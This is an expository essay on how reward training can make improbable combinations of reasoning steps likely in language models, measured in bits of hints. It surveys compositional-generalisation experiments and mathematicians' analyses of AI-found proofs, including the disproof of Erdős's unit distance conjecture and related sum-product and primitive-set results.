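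To count the bits, Gowers imagines a book in which the most useful hints have the shortest codes. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, which takes one bit if 0 means "look for a counterexample" and 1 means "look for a proof". The second might be to generalise the best construction people already had. Gowers asked the number theorist Will Sawin for a third, and Sawin suggested trying a sequence of ever larger number systems instead of a single one, with a restriction on the primes involved. Even with that hint, the rest probably wouldn't be an exercise. Gowers suspects that the whole series of hints would still be fairly short, and that finding Guth and Katz's proof would take quite a bit more help, though he admits that he is speculating wildly.

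Gowers himself raises several objections to the measure. An expert can always do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers changes the measure to something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time it takes to reconstruct the proof with the hints. This still leaves out the time spent exploring the possible hints. A short hint may also be very surprising. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem but had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture, so being told to look for a counterexample would have been worth more than one bit to him. The result also depends on which experts we ask, how motivated they are, and what we count as an exercise.

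We can account for how surprising a hint is by calculating its bits from its probability, as we did for a token. If experts think there is a 50% chance that looking for a counterexample is the right approach, a hint to look for one carries one bit. If they put the chance at 2%, it carries 5.6 bits.

We can now replace the experts with a base model. Let q₁, q₂, …, q_m be the probabilities that it makes each of the necessary moves without a hint, given that it has made the earlier ones. The total number of bits is

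b = −log₂q₁ − log₂q₂ − … − log₂q_m = −log₂(q₁·q₂·…·q_m).

The product in brackets is the probability of making all the moves in one attempt, so on average the model needs 2ᵇ attempts. This is the 2ᵏ in Gowers's formula, with b in place of k to avoid confusion with pass@k. Each attempt takes time t, so the total time is closer to 2ᵇ·t. Copying out a repeated argument adds mostly to t, while a move the model is unlikely to make adds to b.

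Effective support can then be measured in bits. The 8,192 samples that Wu and colleagues drew for some problems are enough for about 13 bits, and a million samples are enough for about 20. The earlier example proof, with three one-in-1,000 moves, needs about 30 bits, and the version with six needs about 60.

The difficulty of finding a proof can differ between people and models. The hints for the unit distance problem would have greatly helped a mathematician who believed the conjecture and didn't know the number theory, but would have been much less help to a model that can already use the theory and tries both to prove and to disprove the conjecture. A proof that humans were very unlikely to find may therefore be well within a model's effective support.

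Researchers could estimate how much a hint is worth by testing a model with and without it. If the hint raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in two, it is worth about nine bits. For the hardest proofs, the model may never succeed without the hint, so the test gives only a minimum. After 8,192 failures, we could say with 95% confidence that a hint which raises the success rate to one in two is worth at least ten bits, but we couldn't tell whether it is worth ten or 100.

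Training could also change the number of bits. If it made each of the six unlikely moves ten times as likely, the total would fall from about 60 bits to 40.

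## Whether training can make improbable combinations likely

Improving every choice compounds over a long chain. Suppose a proof takes 20 choices and a model makes each one correctly with probability 0.2. The probability of completing the whole chain is 0.2²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, so the model needs around 95 trillion attempts on average. If training raises the probability of each correct choice to 0.9, the chain has a probability of 0.12 and takes about eight attempts. Measured in bits, the difficulty falls from 46 to 3. The model has learned no new steps, but the proof has moved from far outside its effective support to well inside it.

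Getting from 0.2 to 0.9 is the hard part. If the verifier checks only the finished proof, a run that draws 16 answers to each of 50,000 such problems has less than a one in 100 million chance of producing even one correct proof to reinforce. The usual algorithms compare answers to the same problem, so if all 16 are wrong, there is no better answer to reinforce.

The model needs far fewer tries if something can check each choice as the model makes it. The model tries until it gets the first choice right, which takes five tries on average, then keeps that choice and goes on to the second. All 20 choices take about 100 tries. Lean doesn't quite provide this check, because it confirms that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem. The model can keep making valid steps without getting closer to a proof, so 100 tries is a best case.

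Training on shorter problems can also help. The model that is right 20% of the time at each choice solves 4% of two-choice problems, so if it generates 16 answers to each, about 48% of these problems will get at least one correct answer. The reward can then reinforce both choices. As the model improves, it can move on to longer problems. When it is right 50% of the time at each choice, it solves 3% of five-choice problems, and at 70% it solves 3% of ten-choice problems. By the time it solves 81% of two-choice problems, it makes about 90% of the choices correctly. If it does equally well in longer problems, it can find the 20-choice proof without training on any successful answer of that length.

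That last condition is the doubtful one. If practice raises ten of the 20 choices to 0.9 but leaves the other ten at 0.2, the chain's probability is about one in 28 million. If 19 choices reach 0.9 but one stays at one in a million, the chain's probability is below one in seven million. So we need to know whether practising some combinations also makes the choices that other combinations require more likely. Researchers have tested this with artificial tasks, where they can control which steps a model has learned and which combinations it has seen.

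### Training on pairs

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes vowels and another collapses repeated letters. Removing the vowels from "tattoo" and then collapsing the repeats gives "t", but the other order gives "tt", so a model that can apply each function correctly can still get the combination wrong.

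Researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. The model solved problems with the function's definition provided, then trained on its own correct answers with the definition removed. After that, it saw only the functions' names. In the second stage, it received a reward for correct answers to problems that used some of the functions. The test problems combined functions that hadn't appeared in the second stage.

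Reward training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Reward training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three functions from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, even though the model had never trained on a chain longer than two.

The type of training also mattered. Yuan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same pairs using rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict its own correct answers. After several rounds, this copy solved 15% of the pairs, compared with 64% for the copy trained by reward. The rejection fine-tuned copy never solved more than 2.6% of the chains of three. This may be because rejection fine-tuning only imitates successes, while reward training also makes failed answers less likely.

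Before training on pairs, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, for example by working out only one function, and in over 35% it misread how the functions fitted together. Afterwards it never ignored the combination, and its most common error was to get an individual function wrong. The model had become much more likely to apply the inner function and pass the result to the outer one. Every problem of this kind requires that step, whichever functions it involves, which would explain why the model also improved on functions that weren't in the reward training.

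The results are lower than the simple chain calculation gives. If the model solves 64% of pairs, it gets each function right about 80% of the time, which would give 51% on chains of three and 41% on chains of four, but the actual figures are about 30% and 15%. Several functions make the string longer, so later functions in a chain often have more letters to process, which may make them harder. The probability of getting a step right can depend on the steps before it, so we can't always predict success on long problems by multiplying probabilities measured on short ones.

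The ability also carried over to another task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A model that had learned the basic skills for Countdown, but had no reward training on it, solved about 17% of the puzzles with three numbers. It solved 35% after reward training on string problems that included pairs of functions, but only about 20% after reward training on single functions. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved only 6%, though the others solved almost none.

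A string problem states which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to carry out a combination that somebody else has chosen. Skill-Mix, described earlier, has the same limitation. In Countdown the model has to find the combination itself, as it would in a proof, so the smaller improvement there is more relevant to solutions no human has written.

### Why separate skills aren't enough

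Other experiments have found much less ability to combine skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) based three kinds of mathematical test on Boden's kinds of creativity. For the combinational kind, they trained a model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. For example, some training problems might involve finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, and others finding the roots of a polynomial. The test problem is then to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.

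Reward training on 1,000 problems made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct much better at the separate skills, but in almost every case it still couldn't combine them reliably. Yuan and colleagues' model also failed when its reward training contained only single functions, so the two results may not conflict. They suggest that OMEGA found so little improvement because its training included no incentive to learn to combine skills. The tasks also differ in difficulty. In the polynomial problem, the model has to recognize that factoring helps to find a common divisor, while a string problem specifies which functions to apply in sequence.

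He, Li and colleagues (2026) made the comparison directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their tasks involve data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. A single-operation task might give the model the list 1, 2, 3 and ask it to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A combined task might follow that insertion with two more operations: deleting the item at position 0, which gives 2, 4, 3, and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. A mistake on the first operation will usually make the later lists wrong too.

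One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of steps. The problems had lengths of 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in the tests. When the combined task repeated one operation, such as insertion, training on single operations helped slightly. When it mixed insertions and deletions, that training helped little or not at all, and accuracy fell as the number of switches between the two increased, much as it did without the training. The copy trained on combined tasks did clearly better on them, and was about as good at single operations as the copy trained only on those. On the mixed tasks, He and colleagues found the same pattern in two models from other families.

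The difference was largest for segment trees, which repeatedly split a list in two and combine the results from the halves. Every copy could do the individual operations almost perfectly. But on the whole task, the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Training on whole tasks helped a lot, though accuracy still dropped sharply on larger problems.

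He and colleagues explain the difference with an upper limit on the chance of failure:

Pr(failure) ≤ C · ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single operations across the mix of situations in the training data. C measures how badly that mix matches the combined task. For each situation, we add up the probabilities of meeting it at each step of an error-free solution and divide the sum by that situation's share of the training data. C is the largest of these ratios.

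If the task has T steps, C is at least T. With 20 steps, a 1% error rate and a perfect match, the limit is 20%, close to the 18% we would get by treating the errors as independent. But suppose one situation comes up in every combined task and makes up only 0.1% of the training data. A model that always gets it wrong could still have a training error rate of just 0.1%, but it would fail every combined task. C is then at least 1,000, so the limit allows a failure rate of 100%.

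An unusual move in a proof is a rare situation of this kind. Even if a model is extremely good at typical steps, its average accuracy is almost no guide to how it handles a step that mathematicians rarely take. Training on combined tasks helps because they contain situations that separate exercises leave out, such as deleting an item from a list that the model has just changed.

### Where the first successes come from

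Including combinations in the reward training isn't always enough either. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of small algebra problems, in which the model has to use the answer to one problem to solve the next. The reward training used chains of three to five problems. It helped a great deal if the model had previously trained on worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, reward training produced no improvement, although the model could solve the separate problems. The paper notes the tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without worked examples of combinations.

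The length of the problems could explain the difference. Suppose a model can solve every part, but passes a result on to the next part correctly only 1% of the time. A two-part problem requires one transfer, so 16 attempts have about a 15% chance of including a success. A four-part problem requires three transfers, which all succeed in one attempt in a million on average. Yuan and colleagues started with two-part problems, while the reward training in *Select and Improve* started with three-part ones. If so, the worked examples helped by making the first successes frequent enough for the reward to reinforce.

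In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) are more pessimistic about reward training. They studied short programs built from a fixed set of operations, using four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They found that the models learned to combine operations from training on examples, and that reward training maintained this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

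A few examples were enough if the model couldn't solve them with a shortcut, but ten times as many that allowed shortcuts made no difference. For instance, two quarter turns equal one half turn, so a model could solve an example that combines them by learning a single operation.

The point about shortcuts can help anyone designing the training, and it may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Most pairs of string functions can't be replaced by one of the other functions, so the training in Yuan and colleagues' experiment probably contained few shortcuts. But that doesn't explain why reward training took their model from pairs to chains of three and four, while Ma and Anand saw no increase in depth. The tasks are quite different, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

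*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next, and found that models trained by reward on joined pairs could solve deeper chains. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy after training on pairs and 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the averages were 78% and 58%. These problems are closer to real mathematics than strings of letters, but joining two problems end to end is much simpler than finding how two techniques fit together in a proof.

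### Why the parts still matter

Practising combinations helps only if the model has the skills being combined. In Yuan and colleagues' Countdown experiment, a model that had learned to combine string functions but hadn't learned the basic skills for Countdown failed completely.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with invented biographies. Their models needed two skills, recalling facts from training and using facts supplied with the question. For example, a question might ask what occupation the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor has. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall who her business partner is and what that person does. The chain from editor to partner to occupation is a path, and each link is a relation.

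Cheng and colleagues first trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict worked answers, without any reward. One copy learned the two skills separately, and the other trained directly on questions that combined them. Both then answered new combined questions.

| Training | Familiar paths | New paths made of familiar relations | Paths with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
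| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

When the relations were familiar and only their order was new, the model trained on worked answers still got 76% right, so it handled this kind of recombination fairly well. The paper's abstract contrasts the 90% with the 18% and concludes that such training relies on memorising, but the 18% is for paths that include a relation missing from all the training questions. The 18% is also uncertain, since another table in the paper gives less than 8% for what appears to be the same test.

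Reward training changed which copy did better. After reward training on 12,800 combined questions, the copy that had learned the separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of path. On paths with a new relation, it did more than twice as well as a copy trained on worked answers to the same questions. Models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less. Models that had reached a similar initial score by training on a small number of combined questions also improved much less, which suggests that having both skills mattered more than the initial score.

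Before reward training, the model with both skills also usually failed early in the path, and 86% of its errors involved facts in the prompt. After training, it failed much later, and 70% of its errors involved facts it had to remember. As in the string experiment, reward training had fixed how the model combined the parts, and the remaining mistakes were in the parts themselves.

Training on just 50 combined questions made the model clearly better at combining the two skills, whether it trained by reward or on worked answers. This is encouraging for large models, which already know many techniques. But the questions all combine the skills in roughly the same way, so a model trained on them learns only one connection. An unusual proof may need a connection that doesn't appear in any of the model's training problems.

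### How far the improvement extends

Countdown lets us measure the distance between training and test more precisely, because we can describe each solution by the shape of its expression. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68% to 75% of the puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

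They also removed one kind of expression, A/B + C, from the training, along with all its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D. Before reward training, the model could write these expressions but hardly ever used them on the puzzles that required them. After training on the other kinds, the smallest model also learned to use the missing ones, starting with the three-number version. It could already write the operations and became better at using them where they were needed, which is the kind of improvement the chain calculation requires.

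Some shapes remained difficult. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, we can write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), since the part in brackets is one third. Dividing 8 looks like a bad way to reach 24 until we know that the divisor is less than 1. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead problem, because the model has to commit to a division before it writes the complicated divisor that makes the division useful.

The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it answered a four-number puzzle with a division of this shape, 77% when the complicated part came first, and 88% when both sides of the division had two numbers. The gaps were smaller for the largest model, which scored 80%, 83% and 91%. A model trained on worked solutions learned the shapes in a different order, so the difficulty seems to come at least partly from the reward training, not just the arithmetic.

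Something similar may happen in proofs. Park and colleagues studied how Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes proofs in Lean, splits a proof into two parts. The second part was longer in 35% of the proofs the model had learned from before reward training, but in 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems afterwards. On a different set of problems, the second part was longer in 13% of the model's proofs, compared with about a third of the reference proofs. The researchers couldn't test the model as it was just before reward training, so other differences may have contributed. But the shift is in the direction they expected, and it suggests that reward training may make the model less likely to write proofs whose first step becomes useful only much later.

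OMEGA shows how quickly the improvement can shrink as problems get harder. For exploratory creativity, Sun and colleagues trained the model on easy versions of a problem and tested it on harder ones. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the training difficulty and by 53 points at the next level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%, even when the training went up to level 4.

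For the transformational kind, the training problems encouraged one method and the test problems required another. A training problem might be to count the five-letter words we can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which we can do by going through the cases. The test problem is to count the words of length n we can make from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. When n is large, there are too many cases to go through, but the only words we can't make are the three that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

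The model got much better at the training problems, but its accuracy on most of the transformational tests stayed close to zero. On matrix rank problems, the model had been unusually good at the test before training and got worse. Counting the words didn't require a new concept. The model had surely encountered the standard technique of counting everything and subtracting what we don't want, but it needed to choose that technique over the one that the reward had just reinforced. Reward training can therefore make an unusual combination less likely if the training problems all reward a more obvious approach.

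He and colleagues also tested their model on tasks that required skills outside its training, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story into a data-structure problem. Training on combined tasks helped only modestly. We would expect this if the training had mainly improved the use of particular operations, though part of the ability carried over.

### Problems the starting model never solves

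In the pass@k comparisons by Yue and colleagues, base models caught up with trained ones as the number of attempts grew. Yuan and colleagues found the same for one or two string functions, but the opposite for longer chains. With five functions, their trained model's lead over the starting model grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They suggest that base models caught up in earlier studies partly because they could already solve most of the test problems, which left little room for reward training to improve them.

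Cheng and colleagues likewise found that, after reward training, the model that already had both separate skills stayed ahead of its earlier version at up to 512 attempts. The model that had first trained on combined questions gained much less, and its earlier version caught up after about 32 attempts. They conclude that reward training creates a new ability in the first case and amplifies an existing one in the second.

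The curves can't establish that the starting model lacked an ability. By the rule Wu and colleagues use, 512 failures show with 95% confidence only that the probability of success is below about 0.6%, and 1,024 failures lower that limit to about 0.3%. If training raises the probability of solving a problem from one in a million to one in 1,000, the improvement is almost invisible with a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model succeeds 64% of the time and the starting model almost never does. We would therefore expect the trained model's lead to grow with the number of attempts if training makes very improbable combinations more likely, whether or not we call the result a new ability. The change still goes beyond sharpening, because the solutions were out of the starting model's reach at that number of attempts.

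Later in 2025, some of OMEGA's researchers created DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. The starting model never solved one family of these problems in any of its samples, so a reward for complete success gave it nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only programs that passed them all. After a long period with hardly any complete successes, the model's accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The partial credit partly served the purpose of checking each step, because it let training reinforce programs that were closer to correct before any was completely correct.

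This method is harder to use for proofs, because a proof with eight valid steps may still be heading in the wrong direction, while a program that passes eight tests out of ten is often a useful start. Even in programming, the abilities DELTA's models learned carried over well to related problems and new combinations of familiar skills, but poorly to problems that required a different kind of solution. OMEGA had found the same weakness in mathematics with its transformational tests.

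Longer training can also help the model reach its first successes. ProRL, the model with 1.5 billion parameters discussed earlier, was trained for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. According to the ProRL paper, it solved some tasks on which its starting model failed at every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that ProRL stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle. Overall, though, ProRL lost the ability to solve more questions than it gained, so a long run can make some improbable solutions common while making others harder to find.

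In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue controlled the pre-training as well as the reward training, by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Reward training increased the number of problems a model could solve in 128 attempts when the training problems were slightly too hard for it, but not when it could already solve them or almost never succeeded. Reward training could also help a model apply a method to problems with a new kind of story if around 1% of the pre-training data was of that kind, but not if there was much less.

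These results explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Reward training helped most when the model could already do the parts and occasionally combined them correctly, and when the test needed the same kind of choice as the training. It helped least when the model had practised the parts only separately or the test required a different approach. Exceptions, such as Ma and Anand's results, suggest that the details of the examples also matter. Nearly all the controlled experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

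Developers can't train a model on the unknown proof of an open conjecture, but they can train it on thousands of solvable problems that combine techniques in other ways. If some of these problems need the same unusual move as the proof, and the model sometimes finds it, rewarding those solutions can make the move common before the model attempts the conjecture. If none do, the move may stay as improbable as it was in the base model, or become even less likely because training keeps rewarding the usual moves.

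## Proofs that join known tools from distant fields

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which problems its models were trained on before they began solving open conjectures, so we can't say how unlikely the models were to find the decisive steps. The proofs are easier to study, and in the spring of 2026 mathematicians worked through three results in enough detail to identify which steps were already in print.

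### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. He conjectured that the average number of neighbours at distance 1 is below any fixed positive power of n, such as n^0.001, once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arbitrarily large sets of points in which the average point has at least n^ε such neighbours, for some fixed ε above zero.

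The disproof generalises one of Erdős's own constructions. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge is at distance 5 from twelve others, because 25 is both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0². It is at distance √1105 from 32 others. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √1105, these 32 become neighbours at distance 1. The number 1105 is 5·13·17, and each of these primes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Every further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours. But each one, starting with 29, 37 and 41, also makes the original distance longer, so the grid has to be much larger to contain it. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

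### One prime in ever larger number systems

We can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, these numbers are called the Gaussian integers, and among them the prime 101 factors as (10 + i)(10 − i). Dividing the first factor by its mirror image, the second, gives (99 + 20i)/101, which is at distance 1 from zero. Extra primes help because they give us more pairs of factors, and each way of choosing from the pairs gives another number at distance 1.

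A prime has at most one such pair among the Gaussian integers, but it can have more in a larger number system. A number field contains every number we can get from the fractions and a few extra numbers, such as √5, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members, so adding only i gives degree 2. If we also add √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33, the degree is 64, and 101 splits into 64 factors, or 32 mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2³² products, about four billion.

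Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed field, whereas the model fixed the primes and used fields of increasing degree. Nine mathematicians explain how this works in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and simplify the model's proof so that the single prime 101 is enough.

One difficulty is that in most such fields the factors of 101 are ideals rather than numbers, and a product of ideals may not correspond to any number. Mathematicians introduced ideals in the nineteenth century to keep prime factorisation unique. The ideals of a field fall into a finite number h of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. If we sort M products into these classes, then by the pigeonhole principle some class contains at least M/h of them. Dividing all the products in that class by one of them gives at least M/h numbers. Dividing each of these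 numbers by its mirror image then gives a number at distance 1 from zero.

This helps only if M grows faster than h. We can increase M by using powers of the factors. Each of the f pairs then gives k + 1 choices instead of two, with k as large as we like, so M is (k + 1)^f. The class number h is no larger than the field's discriminant, which also measures how thinly the field's integers are spread out. In many familiar sequences of fields, the discriminant grows so fast with the degree that no fixed k would be enough.

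Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had found a way around this in the 1960s by studying towers of fields, in which each field contains the one before. A tower's symmetries can be described by d basic ones (generators) and r equations between them (relations). For towers of the kind used here, the tower never ends if r is at most d²/4. In the example with 101, d is 5, so the limit is 6.25. The tower starts with at most five relations, and requiring 101 to split completely at every level adds one more. The total is at most six, so the tower never ends. Its discriminants grow only exponentially with the degree, so a large enough fixed k makes M/h grow exponentially too.

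The next step is to turn the numbers into points in the plane. Swapping √5 for −√5 turns 1 + √5 into 1 − √5 and preserves sums and products. In the same way, each member of these fields has f versions as a complex number, not counting mirror images. If we use these versions as coordinates, the field's integers form a regular lattice in 2f dimensions. A finer copy of this lattice also contains the special numbers from the pigeonhole step, which are at distance 1 from zero in every coordinate. We take the points of the finer lattice whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of zero, then project them onto the plane by keeping only one coordinate of each. No two points coincide after the projection, and adding a special number to a point moves it by exactly one unit.

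The numbers of points and neighbours both grow exponentially with f. If there were 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each, every point would have about n^0.1 neighbours, however large f was. The real figures are much less favourable, partly because points near the edge of the region lose neighbours. In the version with 101, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, published a better result within days, but ScienceAlert reports that even his sets beat the grid only once the number of points has about two million digits.

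### Which parts were new

Most of the ingredients had a history, some of it in applications quite close to this one.

| Ingredient | Earlier use | Use in the disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | Erdős chose a distance that occurs often | Starting point |
| Larger number fields | People counted numbers at distance 1 from zero in a fixed field | The degree grows without limit |
| Pigeonhole argument | Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh needed one number from two ideals in the same class | Gives exponentially many numbers |
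| Infinite towers with control over how primes split | People built codes and dense packings of spheres from such towers | Supplies the fields |
| Counting lattice points in a region | Standard geometry of numbers | Joined to a projection that gives unit distances |

The nine mathematicians call the growing degree a novel ingredient. They say the key novelty is the two lemmas behind the pigeonhole and projection steps, though each has a short proof.

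Sawin explains why increasing the degree was not an obvious thing to try. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one larger field and take more and more of its integers. He calculates that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field we pick. Someone who tried degree 4 and then degree 8 would see no improvement, and would have no reason to think that degree 1,000 might be better. The gain appears only if the degree grows while the region stays the same size.

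Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. On this problem, an expert's sense of what would lead to progress led him away from the solution, though Gowers later suggested that models lack such a sense. The model was more persistent. Arul Shankar, who read its written reasoning, says it spent most of its effort on constructing a counterexample, quickly tried ideas from many areas, and worked methodically once it had found the crucial one.

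### How the commentators judged it

All nine took the result seriously. Noga Alon called it an outstanding achievement and said every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about the problem. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, and Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Daniel Litt, who had helped check the proof at OpenAI's request, said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

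They agreed less about how original it was. Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had listed this one among the ten best a month earlier. The solution greatly surprised him, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He says the proof shows that number theory has more to contribute to such questions than people suspected, but he sees no powerful new geometric tools in it.

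Bloom also lists the conditions a human discoverer would have had to meet. That person would have had to be a good mathematician who spent a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about infinite towers to see that the right ones exist. Each condition is unlikely to be met, and one person had to meet all four. If each had a probability of one in ten and they were independent, which they aren't really, only one mathematician in 10,000 would qualify.

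Melanie Matchett Wood goes further and believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, with about as much work as the nine put into reading the model's solution. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her estimate is hard to weigh because she made it after seeing the answer. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Even someone who had decided to use fields of growing degree would have had to choose the size of the primes, the size of the region and how much splitting to require. Tsimerman's own failed attempt is some evidence against Wood's estimate, although he worked alone and not for long.

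Litt compares the proof to short, clever human solutions of well-known problems, such as Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Such cases have been rare, but he suspects we are about to find more. He suggests that researchers miss them because they share a mistaken belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from an area they don't know. Victor Wang sees the proof as a reminder of how powerful sequences of objects of increasing degree can be. Based on the model's reasoning, he also thinks it probably drew on work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna on towers with split primes. Wood points out that the model's paper didn't properly cite several closely related ideas. So the novelty lay in how the model used this mathematics, much of which it had probably read.

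People soon improved the proof. The original needed many primes at once and a careful balance between their number and the discriminant. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime was enough if the argument used high powers of its factors. The nine describe the model's approach as unnecessarily subtle in retrospect. Sawin also tried to extend the method to the number of different distances between points and to unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles in both cases.

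### From unit distances to sums and products

The growing degree turned out to be useful elsewhere. Adding pairs of numbers from a finite set gives a set of sums, and multiplying them gives a set of products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 42 different products but only 19 different sums. Ten successive powers of 2 have 55 different sums, the most that ten numbers can have, but only 19 different products. The sum-product conjecture is that any large set A has nearly |A|² sums or nearly |A|² products, where |A| is its size.

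Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, construct arbitrarily large sets A for which neither the number of distinct sums nor the number of distinct products exceeds |A|^(2−c), for some fixed c > 0. Trefor Bazett, a mathematician at the University of Victoria, writes in *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning* that people did this only a week after the AI proof by adapting its central technique. This describes the main idea but not the whole argument. Bloom and colleagues say that the unit distance result inspired them to revisit number fields of large degree, and that their construction needed far less number theory. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and took one short lemma from it, but the main ideas and the writing were theirs.

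Bloom and colleagues started from an example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, who multiplied every number in an interval by every number in a short geometric progression, such as the powers of 2. The resulting set A has fewer than |A|² sums and fewer than |A|² products, but only by a logarithmic factor, because the powers of 2 are so spread out. Bloom and colleagues replace the powers of 2 with units, which are integers in a field that have reciprocals that are also integers in the field. For example, 2 + √3 is a unit because multiplying it by 2 − √3 gives 1. In the fields they use, the units form a lattice of d − 1 dimensions, where d is the degree of the field, so the number of units of limited size grows exponentially with d. The saving and the size of the set also both grow exponentially with d, so the saving is a fixed power of the set's size, as it is for unit distances.

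In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) proved that sets of this kind obey the conjecture if the field stays fixed. The sum-product construction therefore also needs the field's degree to grow. The conjecture is still open for sets of whole numbers, the case that mainly interested Erdős.

### Another way to take a number apart

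The problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in April is much less technical. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are an example, and so are the numbers from 101 to 200. The weight of a member a is 1/(a·log a), where log is the natural logarithm. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are large, their weights can't add up to much more than 1. Before 2026, the best limit was about 1.399, proved by Jared Lichtman of Stanford University.

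Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave the model only the problem. In a remark quoted on Hacker News, he said it produced the proof in one attempt that took about 80 minutes. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026) explains the method and develops it further. Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao are also coauthors, and Boris Alexeev works at OpenAI.

A primitive set can contain at most one number from a chain such as 12, 4, 2, 1, in which each number is divisible by the next. So if we generate a chain at random, the probabilities that it passes through the different members of the set add up to at most 1. We want a rule for generating chains that pass through each large number n with a probability very close to its weight, 1/(n·log n), because then the weights of the set's large members can't add up to much more than 1 either.

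Since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935, people had in effect made chains by repeatedly removing a number's largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. Running this process upwards from 1 gives random chains. But the probability of passing through n can be as low as roughly 0.56 times its weight, so the argument only shows that the total is at most about 1.78. Lichtman needed further ideas to reach 1.399.

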